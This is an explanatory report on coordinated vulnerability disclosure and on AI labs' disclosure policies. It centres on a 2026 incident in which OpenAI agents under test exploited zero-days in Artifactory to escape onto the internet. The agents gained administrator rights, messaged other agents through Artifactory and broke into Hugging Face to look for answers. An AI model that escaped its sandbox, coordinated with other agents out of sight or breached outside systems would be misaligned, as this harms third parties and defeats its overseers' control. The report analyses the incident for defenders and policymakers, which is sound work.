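# Disclosing vulnerabilities that AI systems find in other organisations' infrastructure during testing

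## How vulnerability disclosure works and what AI evaluations change

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets a person do something the owner did not permit. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about such a flaw. The usual form today is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder (whoever discovered the flaw) reports it privately to those who can fix it and agrees with them when to make it public, ideally once a fix exists.

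Vulnerability disclosure developed when people found the flaws, and AI models now find them too. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI reported that its systems had already found zero-days in other organisations' software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor, the company that makes the product, did not know about and so has not fixed.

Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, sometimes uncover these flaws by accident. A model being tested for hacking ability may find a flaw in the software around the test rather than in its assigned target. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a zero-day in Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, to get onto the internet, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed. They then broke into Hugging Face, a separately owned platform that hosts AI models for many users. Existing rules only partly cover whom a laboratory should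 tell about such a flaw, how quickly, and how publicly.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Programmers assemble most software from ready-made packages, which they download from public repositories. Many companies use a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for staff and keeps copies. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the ordinary disclosure process, a vendor sells such a proxy to 5,000 companies, each of which runs it on its own machines. A flaw in the proxy lets any user with an ordinary account reach addresses the administrator has blocked.

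An outside researcher notices a flaw in a vendor's software. Before telling anyone, she installs a fresh copy on her own machine, confirms the flaw there, works out which versions have it and records the steps to reproduce it. At this stage she is the finder, and once she contacts the vendor she is also the reporter. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a manual from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes the two roles, though one person often fills both.

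She sends her report to the vendor's security address rather than the public bug tracker, where attackers could read it. If she can't find an address or nobody answers, she can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors, such as CERT/CC or a national computer emergency response team. The American agencies CISA and NSA, with partners from Japan and the Netherlands, have advised software makers to publish a disclosure policy that includes a "safe harbour", an assurance that researchers who act in good faith will not face legal action under hacking laws. Many organisations still lack even a clear way to receive a report, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

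The vendor acknowledges the report and its analysts try to reproduce the flaw. Many reports fail at this stage because they give too little detail to act on or a fix is already on the way. This one passes, and the analysts rank it against everything else in their queue. The researcher and vendor then agree on a publication date and keep the flaw secret until then, a period known as the embargo. An embargo can fail if the secret leaks or if another party finds the same flaw independently (rediscovery). CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the more people share the secret and the longer they have to keep it.

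The vendor's engineers write a fix and then test it, which can take longer than writing it. They can often confirm quickly that the fix closes the vulnerability, but checking that it breaks nothing else takes longer. Microsoft explained in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that it would not rush this testing because even a 1% test failure rate could affect millions of its customers. If the researcher is willing, she tries the fixed version and confirms that her exploit no longer works.

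The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier that lets everyone refer to it by the same name. Many vendors are authorised to assign CVEs for their own products. If no affected vendor has that authority, or the vendor declines to use it, a coordinator can assign one instead. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits it to doing this for the cases it handles. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the fixed version with an advisory that lists the CVE, the affected versions, the fixed version and any temporary workaround for customers who cannot upgrade at once.

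Each of the 5,000 companies remains vulnerable until it installs the new version, and some will take months. CERT/CC calls these companies deployers. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the vendor repaired. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, has seen attackers do this quickly even when the vendor and researcher withheld the details.

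Some weeks after the release, the researcher publishes those details, which lets defenders test whether the fix is complete and helps other programmers avoid the mistake. According to CERT/CC, everyone in the process keeps asking what they should do about what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else needs to be told.

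### How the practice arose

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In those years, a finder had little power over a vendor, who could stay silent about a flaw and leave it unfixed. Some researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing every detail at once to force vendors to act faster. Vendors preferred what they called responsible disclosure, under which the finder told only the vendor until a patch was out. CERT/CC (2000) set a policy between the two. From 9 October of that year, the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could adjust the deadline for unusually serious or trivial flaws and for active exploitation, meaning the use of a flaw against real systems. CERT/CC still uses 45 days by default. It considers this a tough deadline for a large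 organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

Microsoft endorsed the term "coordinated" disclosure in 2010. Its version kept the requirements to report privately and to patch before publication, but added that finder and vendor might release details early if attacks had begun, above all to the makers of protective software. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and now in its 2018 edition (ISO/IEC, 2018), covers how vendors receive reports and publish remedies. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013 and revised in 2019 (ISO/IEC, 2019), covers what vendors do with a report between those two steps. Both standards address vendors. A working group is now drafting a third edition of 30111, which ISO/IEC describes as applicable to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities". That would include a laboratory that finds a flaw in somebody else's product.

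For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. Google Project Zero recalled that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave each vendor 90 days to release a fix, and its example made 90 days the common default in the industry. By July 2025 its tracker held 2,131 flaws under this deadline, and the team had published 95 of them before users had a patch.

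Many practitioners dropped the word "responsible" from "responsible disclosure" because vendors and finders each used it to criticise the other. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes vendors saying that it is not responsible to publish without a patch, and finders replying that it is not responsible to fix vulnerabilities slowly. Katie Moussouris, who wrote Microsoft's announcement, cited the security researcher Chris Wysopal's view that the word was "too loaded", and noted that the drafters of the ISO standard had already removed it from their title. *Responsible Disclosure Is Wrong* (Caudill, 2015) reports that even the person who coined the phrase had switched to "coordinated disclosure".

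Organisations still use the newer term, "coordinated disclosure", to mean different things. Google Project Zero uses it for an arrangement in which the vendor sets the disclosure date, and offers its own deadline as the alternative. CERT/CC uses it for a process that includes a 45-day deadline. Two organisations can therefore both say they follow coordinated disclosure but disagree about whether there is a deadline, which is what matters most to a vendor with an unfinished patch.

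### Who can repair what

How much of this process a flaw needs depends on who can fix it. The invented proxy is self-hosted, so customers run it on their own machines. Only the vendor can write the fix, and only customers can install it. The vendor therefore has to go public, and it cannot alert 5,000 administrators without also alerting attackers. JFrog sells Artifactory both as self-hosted software and as a cloud service. When it announced its fix in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog told cloud customers that they were already protected and self-hosted customers that they needed to upgrade.

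Public package repositories, such as PyPI for Python, serve many programmers from one place. If a flaw is in the repository's own software, the operator fixes it once and users don't have to do anything. A flaw in one of the packages is harder to deal with. The operator can withdraw the package, but fixing it is up to the maintainer, the person or group that looks after an open-source project, often without pay. Withdrawing the package also doesn't remove copies that users have already downloaded or that package proxies have stored.

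Flaws in a live platform such as Hugging Face are the simplest to repair, because the platform owner is both vendor and deployer and can fix the service in place. Users have nothing to install, so there is no patch gap and no need for the usual advisory listing versions and fixes. CERT/CC observes that public disclosure of such flaws is less common. Users may still badly need to know whether anyone accessed their data before the owner fixed the flaw, which the usual advisory does not include.

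### What changes when a test produces the flaw

Unlike the researcher in the example, a laboratory may not know that it has found something, because its model's discovery can sit in the logs until a person reads them and understands what they show. OpenAI's staff looked into an alert about their models' activity in late June 2026 and let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. CERT/CC and Project Zero both count their deadlines from the report, so a laboratory that is slow to read its logs can delay the whole process without breaking either organisation's rules.

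The flaw may also have been exploited before anyone reports it. The researcher tried her exploit on her own copy and touched nobody else's system, whereas a model that finds a flaw during a task may use it to break in. Disclosure policies have long made an exception for active exploitation. Google Project Zero allows 7 days in such cases instead of 90, and CERT/CC shortens its schedule. It is unclear whether a model's conduct in a test falls under the exception. Google's researchers write of flaws that somebody is exploiting "to harm users", which does not fit well when a model is looking for the answers to its test. The difference is small for the system's owner, since an outsider has gained access either way. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists credible evidence of active exploitation among its grounds for going public, but does not define the term.

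The laboratory is often a customer of the vendor, because a model under test encounters the software its own laboratory has installed. The laboratory is then finder, reporter and deployer at once. CERT/CC considers it normal for one party to hold several roles, but this combination can favour the laboratory over the vendor's other customers. Under its policy, OpenAI checks its own use of any product in which it finds a flaw. This is sensible, but it means that OpenAI can start protecting itself before those customers know about the flaw. JFrog, a vendor with good reason to advertise its speed, reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

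AI evaluations also change the incentives to publicise a vulnerability. An independent researcher earns credit for publishing a full account, but a laboratory whose model escaped through the flaw would have to describe its own failure alongside the vendor's. The vendor, in turn, has an interest in keeping the laboratory as a customer, so both might prefer a short advisory. They don't always settle for one. OpenAI and JFrog each published an account in the summer of 2026, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

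One evaluation can also turn up several flaws, along with working exploits. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight CVEs that JFrog credits to OpenAI in the release notes for the patched version of Artifactory. Some of the eight may have been found outside the evaluation, since the two companies' security teams also collaborate on ordinary security work. A working exploit shows the vendor that a reported flaw is real, but it also makes a leak much worse. Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly on the grounds that it normally reveals only one link of an exploit chain, a series of flaws that an attacker must combine, and that finding the other links takes substantial further work. The logs of a successful test, however, may contain the entire chain.

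A large volume of reports is itself a burden, especially for unpaid maintainers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also generally has a human researcher confirm each finding, labels those that came from AI and includes a candidate patch where it can. OpenAI has a security engineer review every report from an automated system. These precautions are for planned searches, where the laboratory decides when to send each report. After an evaluation has gone wrong, there may be no time to space out reports, and Anthropic exempts actively exploited flaws from its pacing for that reason.

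Practitioners disagree about how soon vulnerabilities should be disclosed. Some would let vendors and maintainers decide when a flaw is published; they argue that publishing before there is a sound fix mostly helps attackers. OpenAI leans towards this approach, with a policy that commits it to no strict timeline. Others want fixed public deadlines, and shorter ones now that models make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. For this reason, Project Zero will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 by January 2028, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Still others would treat any flaw that a model has exploited in a test as a security incident, which would require the laboratory to warn the people affected immediately, even if no fix exists.

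## The Artifactory and Hugging Face case, from first exploit to patch

AI agents under test at OpenAI got onto the internet through the company's own copy of Artifactory, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Artifactory's vendor and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the same set of flaws. Most of the dates in this section come from the incident report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

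OpenAI's chronology deserves some caution because OpenAI both found the flaws and had the most to explain. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI describes their subject as the models' behaviour, which is separate from when it told JFrog about each flaw. JFrog gives no dates for the reports it received. Still, many of OpenAI's dates reflect badly on it, which is some reason to believe them.

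### Six weeks before the first report

OpenAI used Artifactory as a package proxy, so agents in its research environment could install software without a direct connection to the internet. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to get online. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents inside Artifactory and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's chronology shows no report to JFrog at this point.

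A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The flaw was in how Artifactory renewed login tokens, which a server uses to identify a user and determine what that user may do.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic in the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

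The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July they overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. Staff restoring the service on 5 July discovered the compromise when they found a user account, repositories and plug-ins that nobody had authorised. They took the compromised copy offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

By the early hours of 6 July they had a rebuilt copy running. They had blocked the part of Artifactory that contained the token flaw and withdrawn a login that many test machines shared. OpenAI reported to JFrog the same day, and on 7 July it resumed its cyber evaluations, relying on these workarounds.

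### What the report of 6 July covered

OpenAI writes that it disclosed "the vulnerability", in the singular. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI account published on the same day as the incident report, identifies it as the token flaw. OpenAI does not say in either chronology whether it also told JFrog on 6 July about the flaw that had given agents internet access in May.

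OpenAI probably did not yet realise that the agents' route to the internet involved a flaw that JFrog needed to fix. It says the people handling the incident had not yet understood what the unintended internet access meant. They had also restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to Artifactory, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, so somebody had thought about the route out. But nothing in the chronology shows that anyone connected it with such a flaw.

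OpenAI states in its August report that it has disclosed to JFrog the Artifactory vulnerabilities "described in this document", which include the May flaw. JFrog therefore learned of that flaw between 6 July and 26 August, 41 to 92 days after its first known use.

There may also have been nothing new to report. OpenAI calls the June flaw "novel" and the July flaws previously unknown, but it uses neither description for the May flaw. JFrog had already fixed a flaw of the same general kind, CVE-2026-65618, in version 7.133.6, which JFrog's *Artifactory End of Life* dates to 3 February. If OpenAI was running an older version in May, its agents could have used a flaw that JFrog had already fixed, and the failure would have been OpenAI's delay in upgrading. This is a guess, because JFrog had not disclosed which version OpenAI was running as of late July, according to The Hacker News.

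### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents regained internet access. OpenAI attributes this to a vulnerability separate from the token flaw. Over the next five days, the agents exploited further flaws in Artifactory. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were active there until 13 July, using credentials that users had exposed online and vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's software.

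Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, because nobody there yet suspected that an OpenAI model was responsible.

That changed on 19 July, when OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. At first it saw no connection with Hugging Face. Its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The combined evidence made the link clear. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had probably been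 involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

This reversed the usual order of disclosure. Hugging Face had discovered the problem, contained it and published a notice before OpenAI knew that its agents had found anything. OpenAI's warning arrived nine days after its agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

The warning therefore did little to speed up the repairs. According to OpenAI (2026), when the two teams connected, Hugging Face had already begun containment, replaced some of the stolen credentials and started reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models. OpenAI describes two of the flaws its agents used there as zero-days, both in the way Hugging Face processed datasets that users upload. Hugging Face could fix both in its own service, but OpenAI's chronology does not date those repairs, so their speed cannot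 be compared with that of JFrog's.

OpenAI could still tell Hugging Face what the agents had done and in what order. It contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the incident, which Fortune (2026) described on 29 July, the day after OpenAI's own update. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work.

### How the fixes reached customers

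When OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, it said it had reported the flaw that gave the agents internet access and was working with the vendor on a patch, but it did not name the product. For six days, the public knew that a package proxy contained an unfixed zero-day but not which proxy. JFrog identified itself as the vendor on 27 July, when it announced the fixes, and OpenAI named Artifactory a day later.

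OpenAI also said on 28 July that it had reported other Artifactory flaws that its models found during the review. The two companies reproduced the problems together and validated the patches. This was presumably easier than it would be with most finders, because OpenAI had preserved the compromised copy's storage and had records of what its agents did.

JFrog's cloud customers didn't need to do anything, but its self-hosted customers had to upgrade. They have to log in to download new versions, according to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. JFrog normally releases a new minor version for them about once a quarter, with everything developed since the last one. The 7.161 line was one of these, released on 27 July according to endoflife.date's *Artifactory*.

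Many administrators put off an upgrade of that size because it can disrupt their other systems. JFrog also fixed the flaws in older release branches, so a company running 7.125, for example, could install 7.125.18 instead of moving to 7.161.15.

The individual severity ratings may have made the release look less urgent than it was. JFrog lists nine CVEs as fixed in 7.161.15 and rated five high, four medium and none critical. But the release notes warned that an attacker could combine several flaws into a critical attack on servers with anonymous access enabled, according to ToolsLib (2026), which cited the news site BleepingComputer. Anonymous access lets people use the server without logging in and is off by default.

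BleepingComputer counted eight CVEs associated with this release that credit OpenAI. JFrog published 13 CVEs the same day, four of which it had already fixed in earlier versions. One of those four, CVE-2026-65616, is a failure to properly check the signature on a refresh token, which let ordinary users obtain administrator rights. This closely matches OpenAI's description of the flaw it reported on 6 July.

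JFrog's advisory lists 7.146.27 as the fixed version for that flaw. Customers on the same branch needed the later 7.146.34 to fix the flaws that 7.161.15 repaired. An earlier release therefore carried at least one relevant fix, though the advisory does not give that release's date. If JFrog issued 7.146.27 in response to OpenAI's report, it repaired the June flaw in less than 21 days, but until 27 July customers had no CVE explaining why the update mattered.

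The advisory also lists no fix for the token flaw on branches older than 7.146, so customers on those branches still had to make the larger upgrade. It doesn't offer them a temporary workaround either, although OpenAI had protected itself with one within a day of finding the compromise. Publishing a workaround in early July would also have alerted attackers, but that objection largely disappeared once JFrog published the CVE.

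JFrog fixed CVE-2026-65618 in February but didn't publish the CVE until the fix had been available for 174 days. The Hacker News found that the record credits OpenAI researchers, so the number of CVEs credited to OpenAI doesn't reliably show how many flaws its agents used in the incident.

### Which CVEs belong to the incident

The CVE records give customers little help in finding out whether an AI agent has already exploited a particular flaw. In late July The Hacker News pointed out that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had matched any CVE to the incident, and that OpenAI had described one zero-day while JFrog had described several. The August report confirmed that there were several. OpenAI said its agents had exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between 26 June and 13 July.

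OpenAI gives a CVE number for only one of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-66384, which let a user write data to the wrong part of Artifactory's software cache. Agents began using it against OpenAI's own systems on 9 July, and it played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had replaced a trusted item in the cache, but found no evidence that any of its systems ran the replacement.

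Version 7.161.15 did not fix this flaw. JFrog lists 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 as the first safe versions and published the CVE on 12 August. A company that upgraded promptly on 27 July still had a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited 18 days earlier, and it received no public warning for another 16 days. JFrog rates the flaw as medium, and an attacker needs an account to use it, so there was a case for leaving the fix until the next update. JFrog also may not yet have known about the flaw.

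The CVE dates suggest that JFrog sorted OpenAI's findings by urgency. According to MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-65921, JFrog reserved the number on 23 July and published the details on 27 July. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) shows that JFrog reserved CVE-2026-65926 on the same day but did not publish it until 12 August. That flaw scores 3.1. Both records name an OpenAI employee as the finder.

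Customers can match the remaining flaws to CVEs only by their descriptions. CVE-2026-65616 fits the token flaw from June. CVE-2026-65617, a weakness in how Artifactory handles packages, resembles one that agents used on 13 July to regain administrator access. The flaw that first let agents back onto the internet on 8 July is harder to identify, because several of the CVEs JFrog published on 27 July describe flaws that would let a user send requests from Artifactory to addresses they choose. Customers had good reason to install all the fixes, but those who could not upgrade quickly could not tell which flaws had already been used in a real attack.

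### How long each step took

The delay looks very different depending on where the count begins.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First known internet access through Artifactory, 26 May | First report to JFrog, 6 July | 41 |
| Agents gain administrator access, 26 June | First report to JFrog, 6 July | 10 |
| OpenAI recognises the compromise, 5 July | First report to JFrog, 6 July | 1 |
| First report to JFrog, 6 July | Release of 7.161.15, 27 July | 21 |
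| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | OpenAI announces that it has reported the flaw, 21 July | 13 |
| First use of CVE-2026-66384, 9 July | JFrog publishes the CVE and fixed versions, 12 August | 34 |
| Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |

The 41-day figure is the least certain because it mixes two flaws. The count starts with the use of one in May and ends with a report that, as far as OpenAI's chronology shows, concerned another. The 10-day figure is firmer because it measures the time from the token flaw's first known use to its report. The 21-day figure is an upper limit for the token flaw if 7.146.27 came out before 27 July. For the flaw that let agents get online on 8 July, 13 days is also an upper limit, because OpenAI had reported it by 21 July but does not say on which day.

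For most of the time before the first report, OpenAI had not recognised what was happening. Its responders told JFrog within a day of finding the compromise. OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem because different people there saw different pieces of it. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, and the on-call responders linked the messages to ExploitGym on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders in charge of detection and response were unaware of the message board's existence or significance. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and it has since begun to change its incident procedures.

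OpenAI also now runs a monitoring system that examines the models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which could have prevented the breach. But staff noticed suspicious behaviour in May and June, and nobody told JFrog. An earlier alert helps a vendor only if the person who receives it realises that a flaw in the vendor's product may be the cause and tells the vendor.

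### JFrog's claims about speed

JFrog wrote on 27 July that OpenAI had disclosed the vulnerabilities "responsibly and immediately". This is fair counting from when OpenAI's security staff understood that they had something to report. They reported the token flaw a day after finding the compromise, and had reported the flaw behind the July internet access within about two days of the alert on 19 July. It is not fair counting from when the agents first used a flaw, but JFrog may not have known the earlier dates then, since OpenAI did not publish its full chronology for another month.

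JFrog's other claim is harder to reconcile with the record. On 5 August it said that OpenAI was fully patched "less than two days after the first security event", but it did not specify the event. The claim cannot be true of an event on 26 May or 26 June, because by OpenAI's chronology JFrog received its first report in July.

If the count starts on 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident, the limit is 7 July. OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory by then, but it describes the protection as blocked paths and withdrawn credentials, which are workarounds. Even if JFrog had also supplied a patch for the token flaw, the system was "fully" patched only against the flaws that OpenAI had recognised, and agents exploited another on 8 July.

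Counting from the alert on 19 July moves the limit to 21 July, when OpenAI said it was still working with the vendor on a patch. OpenAI had cut off its research machines' access to Artifactory on 20 July, which protected them whether or not a patch existed. JFrog's claim could still hold if it gave OpenAI an early version of the fix on 21 July, perhaps for the joint testing. This reading fits JFrog's wording best, because JFrog credits the result to the partnership between the two teams. It would also mean OpenAI had the fix about six days before JFrog's other self-hosted customers.

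On any of these readings, "fully patched" could describe only the flaws that the companies knew about at the time. JFrog published 43 Artifactory CVEs between 27 July and 28 August, compared with the 20 it lists for December 2021 to January 2026. Attackers were soon reported to be exploiting the last of the 43, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

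## The case for letting vendors and maintainers set the pace

OpenAI's disclosure policy set no deadline for JFrog to fix Artifactory. Supporters of this approach think whoever repairs the software should decide when a flaw becomes public, because nobody else can write a fix that is safe to install. A finder can suggest a code change, but the vendor knows which customers rely on the behaviour it would remove and which older versions need the same fix, as several versions of Artifactory did.

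Publishing a flaw before the fix is ready harms users first. Customers who host the software themselves usually can't write a patch, while attackers can start work as soon as the details are out. Some customers could use a workaround, as OpenAI did when it blocked the vulnerable part of its own copy. But not every flaw has one, and a small company may have nobody who can apply one. Deadlines put pressure on slow vendors, but the vendors' customers bear the risk if that pressure fails.

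AI models add to the argument by increasing the number of reports. A maintainer can reasonably promise a fix date for one report but not for 70 in a month, because the time for each fix depends on what else is in the queue. Vendors that Google Project Zero consulted about shorter deadlines warned that a harsh one could push them to fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones, according to Help Net Security. Some vendors might also stop trying, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports.

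### How OpenAI's policy works

OpenAI announced its policy in June 2025 and was still publishing the 22 September 2025 version in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face. The policy covers flaws that people or AI systems find by reviewing code, and flaws discovered while OpenAI is using other organisations' software. It doesn't mention flaws that a model finds while taking a test, but it still covers the Artifactory flaws because OpenAI was using Artifactory.

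OpenAI first checks that a finding has a real effect on security. Its report then usually describes the impact, the affected versions and how to reproduce the flaw. Where possible, the report also includes a proof of concept (code or steps that trigger the flaw) and a ready-made environment to run it in.

A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the review, so no report relies only on the judgement of the person or AI system that found the flaw. A programme manager keeps the records and deals with the vendor.

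OpenAI prefers to send reports to a vendor's security email address or through GitHub's private reporting feature. It avoids public bug trackers and generally stays out of bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay for reports. It usually follows the recipient's procedure but reserves the right to choose another.

From that point the policy sets no timetable. OpenAI normally publishes only when the vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed, but it may also publish without consent in these circumstances:

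- there is credible evidence of active exploitation;
- contacting the vendor or maintainer may be futile, for instance because nobody answers;
- the vendor is unlikely to act, or has not acted with "appropriate diligence";
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, third parties or the public interest;
- the law requires it.

A further clause allows publication if timelines shift or if the two sides disagree materially about the flaw's severity or the patch.

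OpenAI says it may also report a flaw without consent to a coordinator, such as CISA, a national computer emergency response team or a similar body abroad, either in addition to the vendor or instead of it. This could help when a vendor isn't making progress, since a coordinator may be able to reach people at the company whom OpenAI can't, without anyone having to publish anything.

These exceptions are broad enough that OpenAI may publish if a vendor disputes a severity rating. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether, and states that nobody may rely on it. Vendors therefore cannot be sure of having time to fix a flaw, and their customers may not be warned if the vendor takes too long.

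OpenAI said in 2025 that it left timelines open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need closer work with maintainers and take longer to fix well. But it also expected AI to get better at writing reliable patches, which should make fixes faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites models' ability to help with fixes as one reason to shorten its deadlines. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether people can keep up with the reports.

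### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source projects for flaws, and publishes a running count of the results. These searches are planned, unlike accidental discoveries during testing, but they show what happens when a laboratory's models find flaws faster than people can deal with them.

Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates on its dashboard of 2 November. Candidates are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone has checked them. Six outside security firms check them by reproducing the problem, judging its severity and writing a report for the maintainer. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real.

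At that rate, the complaint that AI findings are mostly rubbish doesn't hold, at least for the findings these firms reviewed. But the workload also becomes harder to avoid, since maintainers can't safely ignore reports that are usually right. "Confirmed" is a broad category, which includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

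The dashboard began in May. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied its first totals to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The May figures for candidates and for reports without outside review come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's wider effort to secure important software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
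|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Known patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one nearly tripled. On average, the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the November reports, or 71%.

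Some of the gap reflects timing, because maintainers have had only days or weeks to deal with the newest reports. Anthropic made this point in May, early in the 90 days it then allowed before publication. Timing explains less of the November figure, because by then every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch.

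The true share could be lower, because some of the early reports may have been duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its report count fell between October and November after the company found that many reports duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had therefore received some bugs from Anthropic more than once.

Anthropic also misses some fixes because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, so it uses Claude to look for these silent patches. But it counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it. The dashboard therefore measures how well maintainers are keeping up but shows little about how many users are safe.

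The 3,225 reports that went out without outside review make up 63% of the total. Anthropic warns that they may include false positives, and the 94.2% confirmation rate doesn't apply to them. Some of the reports without a patch may therefore describe flaws that don't exist.

Even a real flaw may be less serious than the model's rating indicates. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. A maintainer who worked through the reports in the model's order would spend time on lesser bugs while worse ones waited. This is a good reason to let maintainers decide what to fix first, and Anthropic generally defers to them in disagreements about severity.

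### The queue before the report

Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Its outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reports had come through those firms. Others had already reported some of the remaining findings. Anthropic says it is holding back many more because it lacks the capacity to report them.

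In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck estimated that the existing candidates would take about 2.4 years to reach maintainers at the pace Anthropic had kept until then (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He acknowledged that not every candidate would pass review. Since May, Anthropic has added about 15,000 candidates but only about 3,500 reports, so the queue has grown.

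Garrity expects other researchers to find many of the flaws that are waiting for review, and worries that attackers will too. Careful review protects maintainers from bad reports, but until it is finished, nobody who could fix the flaw knows about it. Neither an open-ended policy nor a fixed deadline shortens this delay, because both apply only once the finder has sent a report.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool to business customers, they used the Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to go through the disclosure process.

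The capacity argument is therefore stronger for an unpaid maintainer than for a company such as JFrog, which sells its software and employs people to secure it. The argument is also weaker for flaws found during a test. OpenAI's agents exploited at least four unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, which is serious, but a commercial vendor should be able to handle that many reports.

### What maintainers say

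Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. In early 2026 the project stopped paying for vulnerability reports because so many were AI-generated nonsense, some describing functions that didn't exist. By spring the nonsense had nearly vanished. So many good reports replaced it that they put the team "under serious load", he wrote in comments included in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

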